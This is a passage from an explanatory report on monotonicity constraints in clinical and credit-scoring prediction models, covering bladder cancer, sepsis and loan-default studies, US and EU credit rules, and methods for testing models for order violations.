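Abbas and colleagues used 18 predictors in their models. For seven of these, two established European risk systems indicated that a higher value should never lower the predicted risk. The seven were the tumour's stage, grade and diameter, the number of tumours, the rate of earlier recurrences, the patient's age, and the presence of carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive form of the cancer. They trained an XGBoost model with these seven constraints, an otherwise identical one without them, and a logistic regression. They divided the patients into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other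 four. They did this for ten different divisions, which gave 50 rounds, or "folds".

The test changes one entry in one patient's record. For example, if a patient's tumour is at stage Ta, the mildest in the trial, the tester changes it to T1, the next worse stage that occurs in the data, and leaves the other 17 entries alone. The model then predicts the risk for both records. If the predicted risk is lower for the changed record, the two records form a counterexample pair. Abbas and colleagues did this for every patient in the training part of each fold and for each of the seven inputs. The unconstrained XGBoost model gave these results.

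| Input made one step worse | Cases in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The average violation rate over the seven inputs was 47.5%. The constrained model is monotone by construction, so its rate was zero.

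Logistic regression had an average violation rate of 41.1%, all of it from coefficients with the wrong sign. A wrong sign affects every patient in a fold. The coefficient for carcinoma in situ had the wrong sign in all 50 folds, the one for grade in 47 and the one for stage in 41. The 41.1% average implies that only about six of the 200 coefficients for the other four inputs had the wrong sign.

The violation rates count falls of any size, so they do not measure how large the typical error was, and the largest falls are the worst single cases from all 50 folds. The test also takes only one step from each patient's actual value, so it could miss a reversal between two higher values, and a rate of zero would not prove that a model is monotone. Some of the altered records may describe impossible patients. The stage after T1 in these data is Tis (carcinoma in situ), but the test leaves the separate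 entry for carcinoma in situ unchanged.

Still, the test is easy to run and requires only the model's predictions. It found an average violation rate of nearly half in a model that had passed the usual checks.

### Why the usual checks missed it

The unconstrained model had an average AUC of 0.718 and the constrained one 0.723, a difference well within chance (p = 0.47). Calibration did not reveal the reversals either. The unconstrained model predicted too many recurrences overall, and when Abbas and colleagues corrected this with a standard method that rescales all the predicted risks together, the reversals remained.

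Neither measure could have revealed the reversal in stage, because the reversal was present in the trial's outcomes. The cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, 28.4% at T1 and 18.8% at Tis. The test patients came from the same trial as the training patients and had received similar care, so the model tended to score better on both measures by giving T1 patients a lower risk than Ta patients.

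Many developers also look at a plot of SHAP values. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits a single prediction into one contribution per input, which is positive if the input raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it. The usual importance plot averages the sizes of these contributions over all patients, so an input that pushes the risk in the wrong direction gets the same bar as one that pushes it equally far in the right direction. Another common plot shows the signed values, but only for the top ten inputs, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was among them.

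SHAP missed the reversal only in those plots, though Abbas and colleagues say that it missed it altogether. They also measured how each input correlated with its signed SHAP contribution, and these correlations showed the problem clearly. For tumour stage, the correlation was −0.85 in the unconstrained model and +0.88 in the constrained one. The correlations for carcinoma in situ and grade were also negative without the constraints and positive with them. A plot of the signed contributions for these inputs would have shown the reversal.

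Signed contributions are much worse at revealing smaller faults. For the number of tumours, the correlation in the unconstrained model was +0.84, which suggests no fault, but the one-step test found that the predicted risk fell in about a fifth of cases. Signed contributions can also indicate faults that don't exist. In the constrained model, a higher age can never lower the predicted risk, yet 10.8% of the SHAP values for age had the wrong sign. A SHAP value depends on the patient's other inputs and on the comparison with an average prediction, so it does not measure what happens when one input changes.

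Doctors may not notice such faults in SHAP charts for individual patients. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* reports an experiment in which six clinicians compared charts from a constrained and an unconstrained model of survival after prostate cancer treatment. They saw the five most important inputs for each of 216 patients and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, about what chance would give. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more, but the differences were often small. A chart for one patient also does not show how the prediction would change at another cancer stage.

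### A real pattern and a spurious one

The reversals for stage and for the number of tumours have different causes. For stage, the model had fitted an association that was in the data. Abbas and colleagues think treatment probably created it, because patients with more advanced disease plausibly received more aggressive therapy, which prevented recurrences. In this problem, called confounding by treatment, the outcomes combine the effect of the disease with the effect of the care it prompts.

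They checked whether excluding patients with short follow-up had produced the association. It had not, since a higher stage also went with a lower rate of recurrence in the full group of 472. They could not test the treatment explanation directly, because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity that was sufficiently independent of disease severity. That explanation therefore remains a plausible guess, although the association itself is well established in these patients.

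In the trial data, patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as the doctors expected, but the unconstrained model still lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of cases when the number of tumours increased. Abbas and colleagues treat this as their decisive result, since the model cannot have been following an inverted trend in the data. However, the overall trend could be a case of Simpson's paradox, with the relationship reversing among patients who are otherwise similar. The logistic regression largely rules this out, since it holds the other inputs fixed and can have given the number of tumours the wrong sign in at most about six of 50 folds.

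The likely cause is noise from sparse data, as with the law school applicants. By a standard rule for sample sizes, a model with 18 predictors needs 1,454 patients, and 435 patients are enough for only about five predictors. A version with five predictors did just as well, with an AUC of 0.727.

More training data does not always prevent a model's predictions from reversing direction. The prostate cancer study had 85,432 patients, of whom 68,345 were available for training. After surveying five clinicians about which inputs should always raise or lower the chance of surviving ten years, the researchers chose nine that should always lower it. Even with all the training cases, the unconstrained XGBoost model's average predictions moved up and down as the cancer's stage, PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) or Gleason pattern (a measure of how abnormal the cells look) rose. These reversals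 occurred in ranges with many patients as well as in those with few. The AUC was 0.77 with and without constraints. The study does not establish which reversals came from treatment and which from noise, and its one-input plots would look much the same in either case.

A constraint that removes a reversal caused by noise should not reduce accuracy on new patients. But when treatment causes the reversal, the constraint removes information that helps predict outcomes for patients who receive the usual care.

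### Good forecasts that give bad advice

People disagree about whether a reversal caused by treatment is an error. Caruana argues that the answer depends on what the model is for. An insurer predicting how many pneumonia patients will survive should use the asthma pattern, because asthmatics die less often under the care they get. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not use it, because asthmatics are at high risk without that care.

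van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, make the distinction more precise. A model trained on a mix of treated and untreated patients, without regard to treatment, predicts the risk "under current care". That prediction can be useful for planning care or for supporting patients psychologically. But it does not tell a doctor what would happen if the patient received less treatment, since the risk may be low only because similar patients received plenty.

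They find the same problem in QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during follow-up, so someone may appear to be at low risk because similar patients later began taking the drug.

Including treatment as an input does not solve the problem. A New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease gives a woman with a certain profile a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. This difference is not a reason for her to stop taking it. Doctors probably prescribed the drug to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not an input to the model.

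Even a model that stays accurate after a hospital starts using it can be harmful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped most.

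Nobody would notice the harm because the model would appear to improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and that with radiotherapy 60% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. The model's AUC is then about 0.55. Now suppose the hospital acts on the model's prediction and stops treating the fast group, and only 30% of them survive. The AUC rises to about 0.65 because the prediction has helped to cause more deaths in the fast group.

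Good calibration does not show that a model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions, it has not changed outcomes and so was useless for those decisions. If a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients effectively, its predictions for those patients should turn out too pessimistic. *From algorithms to action* (2022) adds that a harmful model of this type can satisfy every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models.

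The radiotherapy example also shows that monotonicity constraints are not enough to make a model safe for treatment decisions. The model predicts lower survival for faster-growing tumors, as doctors expect, so it would pass the one-step test. The harm arises because the groups benefit differently from treatment, and a constraint on predicted survival does not account for that difference.

van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting the risk under each treatment that the doctor is considering, such as the risk if the patient does not start a drug. Randomised trials can supply this, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Ordinary medical records can supply it only with methods for separating cause from correlation, and with data on why and when patients started or stopped treatment.

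### What the constraint did to stage

Abbas and colleagues accept that their constraints are not causal claims and do not estimate any treatment's effect. Under the constraints, the inputs that had pointed the wrong way mostly dropped out, as with a wrong sign in a linear model, and did not make the model raise the risk for advanced disease. Stage typically ranked 17th of the 18 predictors in importance, grade 15th and carcinoma in situ last. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" these inputs. The model would therefore still not show the clearly higher risk that a doctor might expect for a T1 patient compared with an otherwise identical Ta patient.

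The AUC did not fall, because the other inputs made up for the loss, but one of those inputs may still carry part of the pattern that the constraints were meant to remove. Abbas and colleagues removed composite scores that contained stage or carcinoma in situ but kept an input for whether the patient had received any induction treatment, an initial course of therapy. This input could carry the pattern if doctors gave that treatment more often to patients with advanced disease. The one-step test on stage would not detect this, since it leaves the treatment input unchanged.

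Abbas and colleagues argue that an association created by treatment will break down in a clinic that assigns treatment differently, so a model that ignores stage is safer there than one that has it backwards. That is reasonable, but their evidence does not yet show a benefit. When they trained on some of the trial's sites and tested on others, the constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUC of 0.721. They also found the reversed association between stage and recurrence in PHOTO, another British trial, so it seems fairly stable under British practice. The advantage of ignoring it would appear only where practice differs, which nobody has tested.

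The constraint is easiest to justify as a precaution. If a hospital might use the predictions to reduce care, an unconstrained model could lead it to give patients with advanced disease less care because of their stage. The constraint prevents this direct effect of stage without measurably reducing AUC. But a hospital can't learn from either model how a T1 patient would do with less treatment.

### When the expected direction is doubtful

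A constraint can mislead a model if the medical belief behind it is wrong, and some of these beliefs, such as the belief that asthma makes infections deadlier, are less certain than they look. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that 21.6% of patients with severe sepsis and stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. The figure was 35.3% among patients having an acute asthma attack, but there were only 17 of them. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found 22% lower odds of death among those with asthma. Better or earlier care might explain these results too, but they make it hard to insist that asthma must raise the risk of death in every infection. Setting its effect to zero was therefore a sensible choice for the pneumonia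 model.

It is also uncertain whether a worse bladder cancer stage should raise the predicted risk of recurrence. Abbas and colleagues used two risk systems, the older of which is based on patients treated before long-term maintenance with BCG, a therapy that doctors put into the bladder, became part of care. They cite later work on patients who received it, in which previous recurrences and the number of tumours predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. If a worse stage does not make recurrence more likely, a model that ignores stage may still predict recurrence correctly, and a constraint on stage would make more sense in a model that predicts progression.

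Another difficulty is that a monotonicity constraint applies to an input's effect with the other inputs held fixed, while a doctor's belief that smoking raises risk is about its total effect, much of which comes through the diseases it causes. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a British model of death from COVID-19 that included respiratory disease as an input. It gave current smokers a lower risk than otherwise identical non-smokers, and policy-makers in France nearly left smokers out of their plans for protecting vulnerable people. One likely reason for the lower risk is that the model compared smokers and non-smokers with the same respiratory diseases, which left out part of the harm from smoking. Another is that non-smokers with a respiratory disease are more likely to have some other cause of it, such as a genetic weakness, which might also make COVID-19 more dangerous.

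Developers can check a constraint's direction by imposing the opposite one. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, reversing all nine constraints made the prostate cancer model significantly worse at every training size tried, which is good evidence that the clinicians' directions fitted the data as a group. But developers can't use this check to tell whether treatment has distorted the data. In the bladder cancer trial, the check might well have favoured the rule that a worse stage lowers the risk.

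For some inputs, it is wrong to require that risk only rises or only falls. Wang and colleagues describe a model, trained on data from 26,564 patients, for deciding which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The risk curve for body temperature was U-shaped, with high risk at both low and high temperatures, which agrees with medical knowledge. Requiring risk to rise with temperature would have hidden the danger of a very low temperature.

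The physician on the team instead corrected parts of each curve. The temperature curve had several small dips in risk between 104 and 105.5°F (about 40 to 41°C), so the physician made risk rise steadily over that range only. For breathing rate, risk was lowest at about five breaths a minute below the normal rate for the child's age. The physician required that risk never fall as the rate rose from 7 to 40 breaths above normal, and flattened an unexplained drop at very low rates. The team decided against drawing a straight line through the upper range because it would have removed a flat stretch. That stretch reflected the many children with asthma or bronchiolitis who breathe moderately fast without needing treatment for sepsis.

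Treatment can also distort U-shaped curves. Lengerich and colleagues studied blood sodium in three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital system, spanning three decades. The risk of death was lowest at normal levels, between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre, and rose on both sides. But above 150 it fell, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at these very high levels, which probably explains the fall. An inverted single-peak constraint, which allows risk only to fall and then rise, would rule out the fall above 150.

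Better treatment can make such distortions worse. In the most recent of these records, the risk of death was highest for moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and fell sharply when creatinine was very high. That fall coincided with greater use of continuous dialysis-type treatment. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with somewhat lower creatinine might benefit from it too. A model constrained from the start would have produced a normal-looking curve, making this possible gap in care harder to see. An unconstrained model is therefore worth training first, even when a hospital intends to use the constrained one.

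Whoever sets the directions also decides which mistakes are more acceptable. In the sepsis model, predicted risk rose suddenly at extremely high blood pressure. Most of those readings were probably errors, but the physician kept the rise because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. One of the data scientists who tried their editing tool worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool records every change and lets users write down a reason for it, so others can at least review the choice.

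## Credit scoring: what the law asks and which orderings lenders need

US rules fix something close to a direction for only one input to credit models, the age of older applicants. Otherwise, they make a monotone model convenient but don't require one. Researchers often write as if the law had already chosen the directions. Wurm (2026), for example, states in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that monotonicity constraints "are imposed by regulation" in credit scoring, but cites no law. As a general claim about American or European lenders, this is mostly wrong.

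### The rule on age

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally allows a lender to use any information about an applicant, as long as the lender doesn't use it to discriminate on one of these grounds. A lender need not consider income at all, and nothing in the section requires a higher income to help an applicant or an extra late payment to hurt one.

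The exception is age, which a lender may use as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, roughly one that it built from data on past applicants and regularly revalidates. But the system may not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of anyone 62 or older. Under the CFPB's definition of this phrase, an older applicant's age may not count for less than the lender's experience warrants, or for less than the age of the most favoured younger group.

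The second part is an inequality. If s(a, x) is the score of an applicant of age a whose other inputs are x, it requires

s(a, x) ≥ s(b, x) for every a ≥ 62 and every b < 62.

The CFPB explains the rule with scorecards, which award a fixed number of points for each age group. In a model where the effect of age depends on other inputs, the safest reading is that the inequality must hold for every x.

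This requirement is weaker than a monotonicity constraint on age. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points from 30 to 44, 20 points from 45 to 61, and 25 points from 62. The score drops at 45, so it is not monotone, but the oldest group gets as many points as the most favoured younger one. A score that never falls with age always satisfies the inequality, but it could still break the first part of the definition if older borrowers repaid reliably enough to deserve more points than they got. A score that never rises with age can satisfy the inequality only by ignoring age.

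Regulation B also bars lenders from discounting income simply because it comes from part-time work or a pension, although they may consider the amount and how likely the income is to continue. No rule requires an income of $3,000 a month to count for at least as much as one of $2,000.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes concerns the age rule or the duty to give reasons for a refusal. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback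 of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### "Too many late payments"

The idea of a legal monotonicity requirement may come from the duty to explain credit refusals. An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to receive them, and it is not enough to say the score was too low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors it actually scored. The CFPB adds that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form if its actual reason was different.

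These rules require a lender to disclose which factors counted, but not in which direction. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A lender must disclose a factor even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car. So a lender whose model is not monotone can comply by naming the input without giving the direction.

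If the notice does give a direction, it can mislead. Suppose a scorecard awards points based on the number of late payments in the past two years, and a loan requires a total of 600. An applicant with three late payments has a total of 590. The other rows give the total for an applicant who differs only in the number of late payments.

| Late payments | Points | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 622 |
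| 1 | 20 | 592 |
| 2 | 10 | 582 |
| 3 | 18 | 590 |

Suppose a scorecard gives 18 points for three late payments but only 10 for two, because few past borrowers had three and those few happened to repay well. When a lender refuses an applicant with three, the CFPB lets it choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed. If that average is 42 points for late payments, the applicant is 24 points short, and if no other factor shows a larger shortfall, the lender writes "too many late payments". That is true in the sense that the applicant would have got the loan with no late payments, but one fewer would have lowered the score by eight points.

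Correcting an error could therefore lower an applicant's score. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives consumers 60 days after a refusal to obtain details of the negative information behind it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. If this applicant finds that one of the three late payments never happened and has it removed, the score falls from 590 to 582.

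With a monotonicity constraint, an extra late payment could never add points. The scorecard might still give 14 points for either two or three late payments, so a correction from three to two would leave the score unchanged. The reason "Too many late payments" would no longer be false, but having one fewer still might not raise the score.

### What supervisors and European law require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies replaced their guidance to banks on model risk. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks check a model's "conceptual soundness", which includes its design, assumptions and choice of data. The passages on developing and validating models don't mention monotonicity, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance.

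A validator who noticed the scorecard's dip at two late payments would still have good reason to question it, and a constraint would spare the bank from having to defend it. But the guidance also recommends comparing predictions with outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgement. A constraint is expert judgement, so a bank that follows the guidance should be able to show that it chose the right direction.

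Chen and Ye (2023) say in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* that even the most accurate model "will not be accepted" if it breaks the expected order. That may describe how banks behave, but it is not a legal rule. Their American regulatory source is a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC withdrew that handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026), along with 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

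European law is also about explanation and review. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court suggested that an adequate explanation might tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result.

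A lender with the faulty scorecard would be embarrassed to give that explanation, because it would have to admit that two late payments score worse than three, but the explanation would be truthful. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and to a review by a person. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for their data, documentation and human oversight. None of these laws specifies whether a given input must raise or lower a score.

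So lenders mostly have to choose the orderings themselves. The argument from norms set out for the law school applicants applies here too, and orderings also help lenders give defensible reasons for their decisions.

### When a late payment gets later

Constraining each input separately is not enough for late payments. Chen and Ye use a public dataset in which three inputs count a borrower's late payments by length: 30 to 59 days, 60 to 89 days, and 90 days or more. Each delay counts only in the longest category it reaches, so when an unpaid bill passes its 60th day, the first count falls by one and the second rises by one. Because both inputs change, monotonicity constraints on each one don't determine how the model must rank the borrower's records before and after that day.

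Chen and Ye call the missing requirement pairwise monotonicity. A 90-day delay should raise the predicted risk at least as much as a 30-day delay does. Let f(s, m) be the predicted risk of a borrower with s serious and m minor delays, with all other inputs fixed. The strong form requires

f(s, m + c) ≤ f(s + c, m) for every s, every m and every c > 0.

The dominance constraint mentioned earlier requires that adding serious delays to any borrower's record be at least as bad as adding the same number of minor ones. The weak form requires this only for borrowers who start with equal numbers of both (s = m).

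Chen and Ye want the strong form for differences in severity and the weak form for differences in time, such as between late payments in the past two years and older ones. They argue that the effect of another late payment depends on how many there already are, so recent and old counts are comparable only when they are equal. But the same argument applies to serious and minor delays. A better reason might be that one late payment in each of two periods may be a sign of lasting trouble, while two in the same period may come from a single bad month. Only the weak form lets a model treat the borrower with a late payment in each period as the riskier one.

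Constraining each input separately does not guarantee either form. For example, a model could add 20 percentage points of risk for the first minor delay, 10 for the first serious one, and 10 for each delay after that. Risk rises with both counts, so both monotonicity constraints hold. But for a borrower with a clean record, a minor delay adds twice as much risk as a serious one, which violates the weak form and therefore the strong form.

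A model can also satisfy the weak form and break the strong one. Chen and Ye invented an example in which serious delays last more than 60 days and minor ones 30 to 59. The additive model is a GAM with one curve for each count.

| Serious delays | Minor delays | True risk of default | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
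| 2 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 50% |

For a borrower with a clean record, the additive model predicts a higher risk after one serious delay (30%) than after one minor delay (20%), and a higher risk after two serious delays (40%) than after two minor ones (30%), as the weak form requires. But if the borrower already has one serious delay, a minor delay raises the prediction to 50%, while a second serious delay raises it only to 40%. If this borrower is 50 days late on another bill, the model will rate them as safer once the delay passes 60 days and counts as serious.

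If no past borrower had one delay of each kind, the additive model fits the data perfectly, and the fault can't be seen in the data, like the empty leaf in the five-row loan tree. Chen and Ye worry that borrowers would learn to wait until a delay became serious, which would keep that combination out of the data. That assumes borrowers know a good deal about the model, but the model is unfair to those who pay on day 50 even if they know nothing about it.

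The additive structure causes the problem here. In a GAM, the weak form requires the curve for serious delays to be at least as steep as the curve for minor ones at each count. The strong form requires the flattest part of the serious curve to be at least as steep as the steepest part of the minor curve, because any two counts can occur together. In the example, the second serious delay adds 10 points and the first minor delay adds 20, so the GAM would have to raise the 10 or lower the 20 to satisfy the strong form. If the serious curve is flat anywhere, minor delays can't add any points.

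Chen and Ye therefore feed the related counts into one small neural network, which can learn how they interact, and give each remaining input its own curve. They enforce the orderings by penalizing violations during training and raising the penalty weights until the violations disappear. The training checks a grid of points, and they acknowledge that it doesn't certify the result.

### Violations in credit, crime and heart disease

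After removing incomplete records, Chen and Ye had 120,969 borrowers, of whom 8,357 defaulted. They left out age to avoid discrimination. In an unconstrained GAM whose curves were small neural networks, delays of 30 to 59 days became more important than delays of 60 to 89 days once a borrower had more than one.

A second GAM, trained to satisfy the weak form, still broke the strong one. For a borrower with one delay of each length, the three counts contributed 3.9 to the log-odds of default. If the shortest delay ran past day 60, the contribution fell to 3.4, cutting the predicted odds of default by about 39%. The model with the strong form ranked the two records correctly, at 3.1 and 3.2.

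That model achieved the order partly by treating the two shorter kinds of delay almost alike. A single delay added 1.7 to the log-odds of default whether it lasted 30 to 59 days or 60 to 89 days, compared with 0.8 and 1.4 in the GAM with the weak form. One delay of 30 to 59 days therefore multiplied the odds of default, relative to a clean record, by about 5.5 under the strong form and 2.2 under the weak one. Chen and Ye don't report calibration, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate. If the lower one is, the strong form overstates the risk of borrowers with a single short delay in order to keep the ordering.

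Their second dataset records whether 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, committed another crime within two years. The strong form here requires a felony (a serious crime) on someone's juvenile record to count at least as much as a misdemeanour. In the unconstrained GAM, one felony and one misdemeanour together contributed 0.65, while three felonies contributed 0.37. Under the weak form, one of each still contributed more than two felonies (0.50 against 0.37). The strong form corrected this, giving 0.53 for one of each and 0.54 for two felonies, but it also raised the contribution of two misdemeanours to 0.49, from 0.32 in the unconstrained model.

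One reason for the constraint is that a model shouldn't rate the person with the worse criminal record as safer. Chen and Ye suggest a weaker reason, that without the constraint offenders might choose to commit a felony instead of a misdemeanour. This seems far-fetched, since a felony brings a heavier sentence whatever the model predicts.

The third dataset has 299 heart failure patients. Chen and Ye required anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes each to raise the predicted risk of death at least as much as smoking does. The weak and strong forms of this constraint are the same for yes-or-no inputs like these, because both inputs have to start at zero. In the unconstrained model, high blood pressure and diabetes appeared to protect patients, and smoking appeared more dangerous than either. Chen and Ye cite no medical source for their order, and treatment may have distorted these data,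 as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma.

### The same test in four fields

A companion study, *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), applied the weak form to four datasets from criminology, education, health care and finance. The criminology data are the same Florida records, and the unconstrained GAM again gave misdemeanours more weight than felonies.

For the education data, Chen and Zhang used law school grades and other inputs to predict whether 18,692 law students who started in 1991 passed the bar exam at the first attempt. The unconstrained GAM did not properly raise its prediction for good first-year grades, though it kept the required order between earlier and later grades. Among 470 lung cancer patients, it treated an ordinary cough before surgery as a worse sign than coughing up blood or being short of breath. In data on American homeowners who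 applied for credit secured on their homes, it broke both the order within recent late payments and the order between recent and older ones.

In both studies, the models with and without constraints ranked cases about equally well. The table gives the AUC on test data.

| Study | Data | Ordinary neural network | Unconstrained GAM | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ye | Loan default | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
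| Chen and Ye | Reoffending | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.719 |
| Chen and Ye | Heart failure | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Chen and Zhang | Reoffending | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.717 | not tested |
| Chen and Zhang | Bar exam | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 | not tested |
| Chen and Zhang | Lung surgery | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.662 | not tested |
| Chen and Zhang | Home credit | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 | not tested |

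The gains on the two medical datasets are very weak evidence. In the heart failure test set, the error rate fell from 18.9% to 17.6%, a difference of one patient. In the lung surgery test set, none of the three models identified any of the 16 patients who died. The two credit datasets are better evidence, and on those the constraints did not measurably worsen performance.

But each result comes from one random split of the data, and all the networks had only two hidden units. Chen and Ye tried up to 20 units and saw no clear improvement, but neither study tested gradient-boosted trees, which might have lost more accuracy under the constraints. The benchmark on five credit datasets, discussed below, tests those trees.

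### Thin tails and shrinking effects

Chen and Zhang trace the violations to two features of the data. The tails are thin, since most people have no late payments or convictions and very few have four. The marginal effect also shrinks, with each further late payment raising the risk by less than the one before. Where the true curve is nearly flat and cases are few, a little noise is enough to reverse the order of the estimated risks.

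They demonstrated this with simulated data in which the outcome always rises with a count x, such as the number of late payments, but more and more slowly. The outcome was log(10 + x) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and x averaged 0.5. They drew 10,000 cases and checked whether the average outcome rose with each count from 0 to 4. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the averages were out of order in about 8% to 10% of the repetitions.

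A rough calculation gives the same answer. Among 10,000 cases, only about 16 have a count of four, so their average has a standard error of 0.2/√16 = 0.05. The true difference between counts of three and four is log(14/13), or about 0.074, which is about one and a half standard errors, so chance will reverse the order about 8% of the time. The difference between counts of zero and one is 0.095, and each count has thousands of cases, so a reversal is practically impossible.

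Reversals were much more common when the tails were thinner. When Chen and Zhang lowered the average count from 0.6 to 0.3, the share of repetitions with a reversal rose from 3.4% to 29.8%. The share also rose, from 1.8% to 21.6%, when they flattened the curve by replacing the 10 in the formula with values from 5 to 20.

Pairwise orderings break far more easily. Chen and Zhang simulated two counts, one with 1.2 times the effect of the other. The averages broke the order within the first count in 5.4% of repetitions, within the second in 21.6%, and between the two in 69.2%. The order between the two breaks so often because it depends on which of two small steps is larger. From a count of three to a count of four, the true steps differ by only about 0.015, while the noise in that difference is about 0.1, so this comparison alone comes out wrong more than four times in ten.

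These percentages describe raw averages, not trained models. A model that fits a smooth curve through all the counts would make fewer such mistakes, though a very flexible one might make nearly as many. Still, the explanation fits the unconstrained GAM's errors about the few card users in Taiwan who were three or more months behind. It may also explain why the constraints reduce predictive performance so little in the two credit datasets, since they mostly correct for noise in the data on a small number of borrowers.

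The explanation doesn't cover everything the two studies found. A yes-or-no input such as diabetes or a cough has only one step, so its effect can't shrink from one step to the next. The reversals among heart and lung patients must have other causes. Noise is a likely cause because the studies had only 299 and 470 patients, but treatment and overlap between inputs are also likely, and neither study tried to distinguish between these causes.

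## Ninety standard classifiers tested for violations

Researchers picked most of the models described so far one or two at a time, so the violations in them don't show how common the problem is. A 2020 experiment by Sharma and Wehrheim gives a better idea. They trained nine learning algorithms on each of ten public datasets and searched each of the 90 resulting models for a single pair of inputs that violated monotonicity.

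Eight of the algorithms came from scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, and had no constraints. The ninth was LightGBM with its monotonicity constraints switched on. The datasets ranged in size from 205 cars to 32,561 adults. For each dataset, Sharma and Wehrheim used earlier work and their own assumptions about the subject to choose two to ten inputs that should never lower the prediction when they rise. For example, a model that predicted whether an adult earned at least $50,000 was never supposed to lower its prediction when age, education, working hours or capital gains increased.

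### Copy the model, then search the copy

The search treats the model as a black box, so it can only feed in inputs and read the outputs. Because a solver needs access to a model's internals, the search builds a copy that the solver can analyse.

1. Collect the model's outputs for many inputs, about 90% of them random and the rest from the training data. Train a decision tree to reproduce those outputs.
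2. Translate the tree into logical formulas. Ask a solver for two inputs that differ only in the constrained features and that the tree puts in the wrong order.
3. Run the real model on both inputs. If it also puts them in the wrong order, the search has found a counterexample pair and stops.
4. If the real model gets the order right, the tree was a poor copy at that point. Add the real model's outputs to the tree's training data, retrain the tree and return to step 2.

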